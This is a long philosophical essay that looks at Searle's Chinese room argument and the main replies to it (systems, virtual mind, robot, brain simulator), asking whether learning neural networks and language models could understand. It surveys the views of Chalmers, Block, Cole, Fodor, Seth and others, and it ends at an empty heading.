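Bob's instructions would not mention predictions or losses. They would tell him to multiply the number in one box by the number in another, subtract the result from 6, multiply by 2, multiply by 0.1, and add what he gets to the number in the first box. Someone outside may know that the 2 is a length in yards and the 6 is the same length in feet, so that the program has almost learned how many feet there are in a yard. But the arithmetic would be the same if the 2 were hours of parking and the 6 were the charge in dollars, and nothing on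 Bob's paper shows which it is.

Bob also would not know whether the program was learning. If the step size were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the weight would jump from 1 to 5 and back forever, and Bob would keep doing the calculations without noticing the problem.

The program does more than memorise. In *Can computers understand?*, Tisthammerw suggested that on moving finger's view computers could never gain new understanding, only memorise, because the person in the room already models a computer's learning algorithms, but moving finger replied that this did not follow. With a weight close to 3, the program will convert 5 yards into roughly 15 feet, although 5 was not in its training. Copeland gives the example of a network that learns to reverse patterns of ons and offs. It trains on 50 patterns, going through the set up to several hundred times, and if the patterns are varied enough, it can then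 reverse others that were not in its training. This is a modest gain in understanding, in the functional sense, and it happens even though Bob (or whoever is doing the sums) doesn't know what is going on.

A large network has many layers, and the program has to work backwards through them from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it. This takes much more multiplying and adding, but Bob can still do every step. Turing had already proposed in 1948 that a computer program could simulate both a network and its training. Self-modification alone therefore doesn't answer the program X argument. If Bob's ignorance counts against a program that stays the same, it counts equally against one that changes, because Bob can make the changes.

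We could also skip the lessons and hand Bob a box with a 3 already in it. He would then do what he would have done after long training, and the program would give the same answers. Most chatbots are in roughly this position, since their weights stay fixed while people use them. Someone who thinks learning is essential to understanding could say it matters only as a way of finding good weights, but then weights found by luck would do just as well. Otherwise, they have to say that how a system got its weights matters in itself, so that two systems with identical weights could differ in what they understand. Bob's ignorance is not evidence against that extra condition.

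### What "in principle" has to support

Each step is easy, but there are an enormous number of them. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without stopping, Bob would take about 440 years to process one token. The 1,400 delegates in Dneprov's stadium would take nearly four months at the same rate if they could divide the work perfectly. Writing out the weights at four digits each, with 1,500 digits to a sheet, would fill about 19 million sheets of ordinary paper, a stack nearly two kilometres high.

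Training would take far longer. It takes about six operations per weight per token, because the program also has to compute how to change the weights. Training the same model on a trillion tokens would take Bob about 1.3 quadrillion years, or nearly 100,000 times the age of the universe. Tisthammerw's savant would have to do about 33 trillion operations a second to finish in forty years.

Defenders of the argument say that Bob could do all this in principle. That is enough to show that a program consists of steps a person can carry out. Mathematicians likewise accept whole numbers that are too long for anyone to write down. It is much less clear that "in principle" can support the claim that Bob would understand nothing at the end. Readers judge that claim by imagining Bob working with a pencil for an afternoon, and assume he would understand no more after a million billion years.

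One can defend the claim without imagining what so much arithmetic would do to a person. Suppose that someone new replaces Bob every second, reads one instruction, does one sum and goes home. Nobody does enough to learn anything, however long the job lasts. But now nobody does everything the computer does, so no single person's "no" could count as an answer for the whole computation.

Philosophers also disagree about whether slowness matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Dennett considered speed essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin denied that extreme slowness rules out thinking or consciousness. The Encyclopedia adds that meeting extraterrestrials who think a thousand times faster than humans would not show that humans fail to understand their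 own languages. Dennett is surely right about creatures that must react quickly to survive, but understanding a letter does not usually have a deadline, so if Bob's system does not understand the letter, its speed is probably not the reason.

### Neural networks and the Chinese gym

Some critics think the argument's mistake is treating a neural network as just another set of rules. This objection is separate from the one about learning, because a network can have fixed weights, and a program without a network can learn, as many junk mail filters do.

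The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to Searle's Chinese room argument. Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room did not understand Chinese, but thought that it used the wrong kind of computation. They held that the brain transforms vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than manipulating symbols according to their syntax. The philosopher Andy Clark also conceded that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants. He argued that brains matter for their "variable and flexible substructures", which programs like Schank's lack, and that we should look for these at the fine-grained level of the network. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that people don't understand anything, because brains work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves.

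Searle answered with the Chinese gym and with a second argument that needs only one man. Any function that a parallel machine can compute, a serial machine can also compute, one step at a time. Networks in 1990 usually ran as programs on ordinary serial computers. If the man in the room can do the same computation as a network without coming to understand Chinese just by doing it, then the network doesn't come to understand Chinese just by doing it either. The Churchlands had suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of the people in it had, just as brains have features that single neurons lack. Searle allowed that this was possible but said it had "nothing to do with computation".

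That is too quick, because if a gym had mental features as a result of what the people in it were computing, those features would depend on the computation. Searle rules this out by comparing the gym with the man in the room, so he again relies on the man's ignorance to show that nothing else in the story understands.

In Copeland's more detailed version of the gym, the players pass one another plastic tokens, green for connections that excite and red for connections that inhibit. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many. During training, a trainer shouts instructions and the players alter their lists, doing as a group what Bob does with his pencil. Copeland accepts that no player will learn Chinese this way, but denies that this means the whole gym can't.

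Copeland's more original criticism is about simulation. Searle often warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated stomach will not digest a pizza. So it is a mistake to infer that a simulation understands because the thing it simulates does. Copeland points out that the reverse inference, that a network does not understand because a simulation of it doesn't, must be equally mistaken. Searle makes this inference when he moves from the gym, or from the man doing serial computation, to the network itself. Copeland grants that an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. But he sees no reason to believe that people with pockets full of tokens could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections, and he has no firm intuitions about a world in which they could.

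This defence is sound for networks built as physical devices with continuously varying currents. It is much weaker for today's language models, which run on digital chips as programs that work with rounded numbers. Program X is by definition a program, so if Bob does the same operations on the same digits, he is running X rather than simulating it.

Havlík, by contrast, treats the fact that networks run as programs as evidence against Searle. Searle thought that recognising a face depended on special powers of the brain, but ordinary computers can now do it with a suitable program. Havlík also asks what a system would have to do to understand the phrase "red circle on the sea". A system that only picks one of three colours, one of three shapes and one of three backgrounds can make 27 pictures, and we have no reason to think that it understands the phrase. A trained network can produce a new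 picture each time, with a different red and a different sea. This shows that Searle underestimated what programs could do. But in the Chinese Room, the program's answers are already perfect, so better performance does not refute the argument.

*Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) presents a more promising argument for networks. The philosopher David Chalmers agrees that Searle's argument is aimed at networks as well, because nearly all of them run as programs, but he sees a difference in what the program manipulates. In a traditional AI program, the rules move around the symbol ELEPHANT, and that same symbol is supposed to represent elephants. It has no relevant inner structure, and APPLE would do just as well as a label. In a network, the rules apply to single nodes and connections, which nobody expects to mean anything. A pattern of activity across many nodes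 represents elephants, if anything does, and each node in the pattern affects what happens next.

Chalmers therefore proposes a change to Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. He argues that the premise is false as stated, because brains have semantics even though they also follow rules at the lowest level, the laws of physics. The intuition behind the premise is that shuffling words according to rules does not give those words a meaning. So the premise should say only that syntax at one level is never enough for semantics *at the same level*. This revised premise may count against SAM, but it does not count against networks.

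Searle's serial argument does not help him here, because Chalmers is not relying on parallel hardware. If Bob works through a network one multiplication at a time, the rules still apply to single numbers and any representations are still patterns of many numbers. A fluent Chinese speaker would follow the conversation in Searle's original room, but in Bob's place, with a list of weights and a pencil, she would be as lost as he is. Since even someone who knows the language could not follow the conversation by doing Bob's job, his failure to follow it is not much evidence that there is nothing to follow.

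Chalmers overstates the contrast between networks and symbols, however. He says that swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would disrupt a network, whereas symbols are interchangeable. But someone could renumber all the nodes in a layer, along with their connections, and the network would work exactly as before, with different lists of numbers standing for elephants and dogs. The network depends on how the patterns relate to one another and to the weights. Symbols in a traditional program also have relations, and Chalmers considers an appeal to those relations the most promising reply for traditional AI. He also admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from lower-level rules, although he says the brain presents the same mystery. His argument removes one reason for thinking that networks cannot understand, but it does not show that any of them do.

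### Could the operator learn Chinese?

Another way to add learning to the room is to say that the operator would learn. Searle says that the operator, in the room as he describes it, has no way to learn the meaning of any symbol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane thought that if Searle not only memorised the rules and the data but also started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would plausibly soon realise what the symbols meant.

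The man would no doubt learn Chinese, as many people who move to China do. But he would learn it by seeing what people do with the words, using his own eyes and intelligence. The rule book could help or hinder him. Crane accepted that if understanding depends on the outside world, thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols, so he was not defending the view that Searle attacked.

The semiosis reply is a bolder argument, in which the operator stays in the room and the program would teach her a language using only text. (Semiosis is the process of interpreting signs.) Suppose that a woman who has never seen writing receives a copy of *The Adventures of Pinocchio* in English. Following the program's instructions, she groups symbols that occur in similar places. She finds that "said", "cried" and "asked" belong together because they often appear next to quoted speech, and that "I" occurs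 mostly inside it. She then hypothesizes that the first group has to do with making marks like these, and that "I" refers to whoever makes them. Eventually she writes "I said" about something she has just written. If she has learned even this much English by running a program, the claim that no program could teach its operator a language is false.

The weak point is the hypothesis. The woman already knows what it is to make marks with a stick, and she connects the new words with something she understands. Suppose the instructions were written like Bob's, as operations on digits, so that the hypothesis became a change in the contents of some box. The program would do the same work and produce "I said" at the same point, but Bob would have no reason to connect any of it with writing. What the operator learns depends on the wording of the instructions and on what the operator already knows,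 even when the program is the same.

The semiosis reply changes the subject from the program's learning to Bob's. When program X learns, numbers on paper change. Bob's brain changes if he learns something too, but the program would run just as well without that. A supporter of strong AI needs the changes on paper to be enough for understanding, since nobody thinks that a computer understands Chinese because its processor has separately learned the language.

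### Whose knowledge is in the weights?

Learning does weaken one objection to machine understanding, that the machine merely reflects its designer's understanding. In *Can computers understand?*, TheStatutoryApe asked whether this was true of the cabinet. It is, since the designer thought of every question and printed every answer. SAM is similar, since Schank's team wrote its script. But a weight can approach 3, the number of feet in a yard, even if the person who wrote the rule for adjusting it doesn't know that number.

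Whoever supplied the 6 did know. The text that trains a language model likewise comes largely from people who knew what they meant, so a critic can say that the model reflects their understanding instead of its programmers'. Bob's case doesn't help decide whether the model does more than that, because he would write the same digits either way.

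## Whether the operator's ignorance shows that nothing understands

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that Bob understands no Chinese. Showing that nothing else in the story understands it is harder, but without that step the creation claim survives. The usual candidates for something else that understands Chinese are the whole system that Bob belongs to and a new mind that the program creates as it runs.

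### The system and its parts

The first objection Searle answered in 1980 was the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols, and the system as a whole understands the stories.

Ned Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, separated a negative claim in the systems reply from a positive one. The negative claim is that Searle can't infer that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man doesn't, just as we can't infer that Bill's company has never sold uranium to North Korea from the fact that Bill hasn't. The positive claim is that the man, the program and the paper together do understand Chinese. The negative claim is clearly right, and it is enough to resist the argument. The positive claim needs evidence, and the main evidence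 in the story is that the answers are good.

Schmied (2004), in *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, tests whether Searle or the room is answering the questions by taking the program out of the room. Searle is unchanged, but the people outside no longer get sensible Chinese. So a computer running the program has something that Searle alone lacks, namely the program.

Searle found it so implausible that a man who understands no Chinese could become part of something that does, just by acquiring some bits of paper, that he felt embarrassed to answer the idea. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in part, he told a critic that all the paper in the world would add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. The critic replied that nobody had said it would. This seems fair, because a car can carry passengers even though installing an engine in it doesn't give the engine that power.

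### Memorising the rule book

Searle's main answer to the systems reply is to put the whole system inside the man. Suppose the man memorises the rules and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. He still has no idea which Chinese word means "hamburger", and since the system is now only a part of him, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's later idea that a man with a failing memory can regain some of his abilities by keeping a notebook. If abilities can move from a head to a notebook, they should be able to move the other way, so a man who absorbs the entire system should gain all its abilities.

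But Searle now infers that a part of the man lacks understanding because the man himself lacks it, and this doesn't follow either. Copeland's counterexample, which the Encyclopedia reports, is that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a cricket ball can't solve a tensor equation.

Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are not remotely alike, since the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This describes well what the man knows while he is working, but it doesn't obviously describe what the Chinese subsystem knows, if it knows anything. Chinese looks like squiggles to people who can't read it, and the dispute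 is about whether the subsystem can.

Searle also complained that the reply would attribute understanding to too many things. His stomach takes things in, puts things out and, at some level of description, runs a program in between, so it should understand too. A supporter of strong AI can easily answer that only the right programs produce understanding, and that the stomach, which can't answer questions, isn't running one of them. Searle's underlying worry is better than his example. People who credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding only because its answers would fool a native speaker are assuming that fooling a native speaker is enough, and he designed the room to challenge that assumption.

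Block denied that memorising makes the man identical with the system. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* arranges his words and Searle's as a dialogue. In it, Block points out that the scratch paper is still there. The man used to copy a symbol from one sheet to another, and now he copies it from one mental sheet to another. He does the processor's job and also simulates the other components.

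Block then turns the work into a nine-to-five job. You start following the program on Monday morning, concentrating so hard on the rules that you never try to guess what anything means. If somebody speaks to you in English during working hours, you ask them in Chinese to speak Chinese. You might even say "No speak English" in a bad accent, because the person the program describes once learned that phrase, and you might not recognise it as English. You look at your watch now and then, but that is no more part of the program than a computer's heat is part of its program. At five you stop, and you react to Chinese like any other English speaker who doesn't know the language.

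According to Block, two intelligent systems share your body, and the Chinese one may have thoughts even if you are unaware of them. He compares this with multiple personality, in which one personality is often unaware of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher David Cole with making the same comparison in 1984. It also reports that the philosopher John Haugeland objected to Searle's question of what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that supposedly produce another mind. Haugeland thought the answer doesn't matter, because Searle is only the implementer.

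These replies show that something else in the man's head could understand Chinese even though he doesn't, but they don't show that anything does. In a case of multiple personality, both personalities depend on a brain that everyone agrees can understand things. The Chinese system also depends on such a brain, but only because the man uses his to follow instructions, and the original question was whether following instructions in this way can support a mind.

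Schmied, by contrast, argues that a man who has memorised the program does speak Chinese, so Searle needs a new reason to deny that he understands it. An example William Robinson gave in the online discussion of *Minds, Brains and Turing* (Harnad, 2011) provides one. If told in Chinese that he could get a hamburger by pressing a green button, the man would reply politely in perfect Chinese but, however hungry he was, would not press the button. Like Bob with the message about the fire, he can't use what he has been told.

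In *Can computers understand?*, moving finger argued that once the man has memorised the rules, his consciousness is still only the operator, and the understanding is in the rules. Tournesol thought this led to a contradiction. If consciousness is part of understanding, and handling symbols is all there is to understanding, then the man should be conscious of understanding Chinese, and he isn't. But this is a contradiction only if the man is supposed to understand. Tournesol's better point in the same exchange was that anyone who avoids the problem by saying that the system understands without being conscious has admitted that its understanding is "half-baked" compared with a person's, at least if consciousness is part of what people mean by "understanding".

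### Virtual minds

The systems reply is awkward because a system consisting of a man, some stationery and a building is an odd thing to credit with understanding. The virtual mind reply avoids this problem with the claim that a running program can create a new agent, which is neither the operator nor the whole system. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky suggested a version of it in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

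The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with video games. A single console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console can't be both clever and stupid, so these are traits of the characters and not of the console, even though the characters exist only because the console is running.

Cole developed this reply in the most detail. He first observed that Searle says very little about the conversation in the room. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a native speaker would have to answer questions about itself. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you, where do you live and what did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height, address or breakfast. His memories and opinions don't affect them, and he personally contributes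 only his willingness to work hard. Cole concluded that *if* running the program creates any understanding, whoever understands is not Searle.

He then imagined a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express a different set of memories and beliefs, and include a denial of knowing the other language. Suppose there is a mind behind each set of answers, and call them Chen and Kim. Chen understands Chinese but not Korean, and Kim the reverse, so Chen is not Kim. The one operator can't be identical with both, and there is no reason to identify the operator with one rather than the other. The same is true of the system as a whole. So Chen and Kim are distinct from each other, from the operator and from the system.

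The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that there are minds behind the answers. A novelist who knows both languages could write letters from Chen and from Kim, each denying any knowledge of the other's language, and nobody would conclude that Chen and Kim had minds of their own. Cole can reasonably reply that the letters depend on the novelist's understanding of both languages, while nobody in the room has such understanding. A critic can still trace the understanding behind the answers to the people who wrote the program.

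If a program learns, it is harder to trace everything it does to its programmers. Tisthammerw described a room that learns a visitor's name, and concluded that the room had learned it only metaphorically, since the person inside doesn't know the name. But the program's author needn't have known it either, so if anything knows the name, it is neither the operator nor the programmer.

The same point applies to opinions. Suppose Bob has two sets of notebooks for program X, both blank at the start. In the mornings he uses one set to run X on letters from people who love opera, and in the afternoons he uses the other on letters from people who hate it. After a very long time, the morning notebooks lead to enthusiastic answers about Verdi and the afternoon ones to rude answers, though Bob has never heard of Verdi. The operator and the learning rules are the same, so if there is someone who loves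 opera and someone who hates it, the difference between them is in what Bob wrote in the notebooks. Unlike Cole's Chen and Kim, whose beliefs come from the program and its database, these two get theirs from experience, or at least from letters.

None of this removes the "if". A visitors' book also acquires names that its printer never knew, and it understands nothing. What X does with a name is much more impressive, but how much that matters depends on whether "understand" has its functional sense or its awareness sense. In the functional sense, storing a name and using it appropriately is a small part of what understanding requires, and Bob isn't the one doing it. In the awareness sense, the notebooks show only whose awareness it would be if there were any.

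### Harnad, Penrose and an experiment

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against both replies. In the discussion with Robinson, he said that when Searle runs the program, Searle is not understanding Chinese, "and nor is anyone or anything else". For Harnad, understanding means having both the right abilities and a certain feeling, because it feels like something to understand Chinese. Searle would know that he lacked that feeling.

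Searle would know this about himself, but Harnad's "anything else" is harder to justify. In the same discussion, Harnad says that nobody could be certain whether a robot with all our abilities felt anything without being that robot. If so, Searle can't be certain about a virtual mind either, because he isn't it. Harnad might answer that once Searle has memorised everything, no part of the system is separate from him. But that answer depends on the point in dispute with Block, which is whether memorising makes the man and the system the same thing.

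According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea of a virtual mind by imagining the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very implausible that carrying out the steps would produce a disembodied understanding with no effect on the consciousness of the people involved. The idea is strange, but much of what happens in an ordinary head has no effect on consciousness, including whatever turns a stream of sound into separate words. And a person doing one sum in a calculation spread across India would hardly expect to notice the result.

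Cole challenges the inference from the operator's ignorance with a thought experiment in which each of an English speaker's neurons is conscious and knows that its neighbours keep dousing it with chemicals. None of the neurons understands English, so they would find it implausible that this process produces somebody who does, but they would be wrong. The example shows that the parts of a system are badly placed to judge what the whole can do. It does not make the room a good candidate for understanding, though, since people know from their own case that brains can understand, and they have no such knowledge about rooms.

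Bishop (2020) defends Penrose's conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, arguing that computing machinery cannot understand anything and that people who expect it to are making what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, which is treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, had accused Searle of the same mistake in 1988. In her view people understand English and brains don't, so Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the part of the robot that serves as its brain. Because the same accusation can be made against both sides, it probably won't settle much.

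The psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried to settle the matter with an experiment in 2005, and the Encyclopedia describes the result as negative for the virtual mind theory. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small number system in which adding or multiplying two numbers always gives a number in the system. With the numbers 0 to 4, for example, 3 + 4 = 2, because the count returns to 0 after 4. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so uninformed participants saw only rules for getting from some letters to others. They began with a table of the rules and eventually memorised it, much as Searle's man memorises his book.

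The uninformed participants mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what they meant. To look for hidden knowledge, Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the letters stood for. The patterns were very similar, but he attributed this to how much people had to hold in memory and to the way one response can prepare the next. After allowing for these effects, he found no sign that anything in the uninformed participants tacitly understood the letters as numbers.

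This result supports the claim that people can follow rules without learning what the rules are about, but it is much weaker evidence against virtual minds. Nobody thinks a small table of letters could produce a mind, so supporters of the virtual mind reply would have predicted the same result. A program that might produce one would be far too long for anyone to learn in a laboratory.

### Whether the example misleads

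Many critics think people's reactions to the room are weak evidence. Daniel Dennett called the argument an "intuition pump", a story that produces a conviction without giving good reasons for it. Similar stories long predate Searle's. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine as big as a mill. Visitors walking around inside would find only parts pushing other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that no machine perceives. But visitors to a brain of that size would find nothing to explain a perception either.

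The Churchlands answered Searle with a story about a luminous room. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, light consists of electromagnetic waves, which anyone can produce by waving a magnet. A sceptic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Visible light oscillates several hundred trillion times a second, whereas a person can wave a magnet at most a few times a second. The darkness is therefore no evidence against Maxwell's theory.

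The psychologist Steven Pinker took the comparison literally. He argued that Searle had slowed down a mind's computations until people no longer recognised them as understanding, just as the sceptic had slowed down the waves until people no longer recognised them as light. Pinker thinks this slowness misleads the audience, so the room might understand after all. Dennett, by contrast, holds that speed is essential to intelligence itself. On his view the room lacks intelligence, but a fast computer running the same program might have it. The program would then be enough only when something runs it fast enough, which is a version of the extra-condition claim. Maudlin denies that slowness rules out thinking, so his view does not need this condition.

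The room's slowness is probably not the main reason people think it understands nothing. Tisthammerw's savant calculates as fast as a chip, and he doesn't seem to understand Chinese any better than Searle does.

The luminous room analogy has a more general weakness. Physicists accept that slow waves and visible light are the same kind of thing because Maxwell's theory explains how one becomes the other as the frequency rises, and experiments support it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how computation becomes understanding, and Searle denied that there was anything for such a theory to describe. He wrote in his 1980 paper that a program has no causal powers except to produce its next stage when the machine is running, so a faster program would just reach its later stages sooner. The Churchlands are right that failing to notice understanding in the room does not prove there is none. But their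 analogy gives no reason to think it is there, and they agreed with Searle that it wasn't.

Most philosophers share Searle's reaction. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About 67% said that it doesn't understand and 18% said that it does, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). The remaining 15% or so chose neither.

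These figures count against the systems reply, since the question was about the room and not the man. They support Searle less than they seem to, because a philosopher can deny that the room understands and still expect some other computer to understand. In the same survey, by the same blog's figures, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, at 33%. Functionalists define mental states by what they do and not by what they are made of, which is the general approach Searle wanted to refute. Unless the two questions went to very different people, many functionalists must have declined to say that the room understands. Some may have pictured a lookup table, and others may think that understanding requires a body.

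### What the hardware could add

Tisthammerw asked what a chip could add if Bob performs the same operations. Searle's answer, applied to brains, is that the operations are not what matters for understanding.

Searle made this clearest in his response to the brain simulator reply, in which the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the program with an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man follows an English rule book to open and shut the right valves, and the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because such a simulation copies only the pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

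Cutrona (2005), in *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room*, considers a very similar device and reaches the opposite conclusion. His program simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker called Zhang, and he thinks it would have a mind and understand Chinese even with Searle running it. He considers Searle's ignorance irrelevant, since a man can produce sausages by turning the handle of a machine without knowing how to make them. The analogy is right about the operator, but it doesn't settle whether the program understands, because everyone can recognise a sausage, while Searle and Cutrona disagree about what the program produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's evidence has also changed. In the original room he could report that he did not understand, whereas here he relies on the feeling that plumbing is not the sort of thing that could understand.

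Searle didn't say what the brain's special powers are, and he thought that was a question for science. He allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff, and compared this with the question of whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry from chlorophyll's. Pinker objected that the powers seem to lie in how the neurons are connected, because the connections do the information processing, and a computer can copy connections. Tisthammerw rejected Searle's answer for the opposite reason, believing that nothing physical could be the source of such powers.

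Chalmers parodies the view that programs are too abstract to produce minds by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Chalmers is right that running a program, like baking, is a physical process. But Searle could reply that someone who follows the recipe exactly, but with sand instead of flour, does not get a cake.

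The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave another reason for thinking that Bob's robot differs from the original. In a 1991 exchange with Searle, which the Encyclopedia summarises, he proposed that a system runs a given machine only if each symbol directly causes the next step. In the room, a symbol leads to the next one only through a man who reads it, consults a book and decides to follow its instructions. On Fodor's definition, then, Searle's setup does not run the same machine as a Chinese speaker's brain, so it is no evidence about what that machine can do. Searle replied that this was perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms of his argument, since it implied that the man fails to carry out the steps because he sets out to carry them out.

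If Fodor were right, the program X argument would fail because it wrongly assumes that Bob can run X by hand. His view has some support, since a chip goes to the next step because of its voltages, while Bob does so because he knows English and wants to help. But when people ask which program a system is running, they don't usually care how its components work. Turing's human computers did the same sums as the machines that replaced them, yet Fodor's rule would imply that they had not been running the same procedures. He needs an independent reason to think that having a person carry out the steps makes a difference to understanding, and without one the rule looks designed to get the answer he wanted.

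Fodor's rule is even less attractive in cases where the person is responsible for very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient called Otto, who has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons fit an artificial replacement beside each neuron that fails. Unknown to Otto, a radio link connects the replacements to Searle, who sits in his room and works switches according to a program, so that each replacement responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The rest of Otto's brain works as before, so he goes on talking and behaving as usual. Eventually Searle is running Otto's whole brain.

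At the start Otto understands English. There are three possibilities for the end:

- He still understands. In that case a system that Searle operates by following rules can understand things that Searle knows nothing about, which is what supporters of the virtual mind reply have been saying.
- His understanding stopped at some particular replacement. It is hard to believe that one neuron among tens of billions could matter so much.
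- His understanding faded. Halfway through, Otto would have understood much less than before while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.

In a 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn considered such a case, with computer chips in place of the radio link. He wrote that Searle's view seems to imply that you would keep speaking just as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Chalmers has argued at length that it is implausible for conscious experience to fade in this way. If his experience faded, Otto would still be rational and attentive, with his other beliefs in order, yet he would be completely wrong about what he was experiencing at that moment.

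Otto clearly keeps his understanding in the functional sense, because the story stipulates that his abilities stay the same. The argument that he also keeps his awareness is strong but not conclusive. People with some kinds of brain damage deny obvious deficits, such as blindness, although their other beliefs are usually disturbed as well. The argument also assumes that a device can take over everything a neuron contributes. A replacement that only receives and sends signals would leave out the neuron's metabolism, its growth and its effects on the fluid around it. The story stipulates that none of these affects Otto's behaviour, but whether they affect his awareness is the question the story is supposed to answer.

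Two arguments from 2025 concern what such a replacement would leave out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth challenged the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argued that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. He held that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is, so there may be no program that could be taken out of a brain and run on something else. He considered artificial consciousness possible but unlikely on the current path, and more plausible for machines that more closely resemble brains or living things.

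Block was more guarded. He distinguished the computational roles that brain processes play from the biological mechanisms that play them, and argued that most theories of consciousness leave out the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary. People who judge by roles will find sophisticated AI systems better candidates for consciousness than simple animals, and people who judge by mechanisms will find the reverse. This fits his earlier defence of the systems reply, which was about thinking and understanding Chinese, not consciousness. In 1978 he had already doubted that a system of people imitating neurons could feel pain, however well they imitated them.

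Seth and Block at least give Tisthammerw the right kind of answer. Two devices can perform the same operations through different physical processes, and those processes might matter for awareness. If they do, Bob's robot could lack awareness, but so could the robot with a chip, since neither the chip nor Bob's rule book has a metabolism. Neither Seth nor Block has an established account of which biological processes produce consciousness and how, so the case for biology remains unproven.

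In *Can computers understand?*, Tournesol had proposed waiting for such an account. Under this proposal, researchers would first work out how the brain physically produces consciousness and then check whether a machine has the right kind of physics. When moving finger objected that this was an explanation, not a test, Tournesol replied that it was a test based on an explanation. That order is sensible, but it means nobody can run the test yet.

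## Whether learning can give symbols meaning

Besides biology, a program might lack a connection between its symbols and the world. The digits on Bob's paper seem unconnected to anything outside the room, and many philosophers think the right connection would give them meaning. Learning might matter because it creates that connection.

### Giving the room a body

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or because somebody described hamburgers in terms of things they had seen and eaten. According to the robot reply, a computer could learn what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means in the same way if it had a robot body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Margaret Boden, Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Stevan Harnad among those who have endorsed some version of this reply.

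Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. The man now receives digits on the tape as well as characters under the door, and he follows the rule book to process both. The digits come from a video camera, but he doesn't know that. He has more work to do, but he still doesn't know what a hamburger is.

Tisthammerw's robot version of program X relies on the same answer, which is right about the operator but less convincing about the robot. A person's brain receives nerve signals, which look no more like a hamburger than digits do, so the form of the signals can't be what stops the robot from understanding. The Encyclopedia adds that if the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle sat inside following his notebooks, Searle would not be guilty, because he is not the one acting.

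Fodor made a related objection in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have them. In his view, a little man reading digits inside the robot's head isn't the right connection, but Searle was wrong to infer that no other connection would work. Nobody knew, though, what the right connections were.

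Cameras and wheels are not enough by themselves to give a robot's symbols meaning. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) gives the example of Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could perceive its surroundings, interpret sentences, and make and carry out plans. Its programmers had carefully mapped out how its symbols related to one another and to the world. A critic can therefore say of Shakey, as critics say of SAM, that any understanding belonged to the people who built it. The robot reply is more persuasive if the robot learns for itself what its symbols correspond to.

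### The Chinese dictionary

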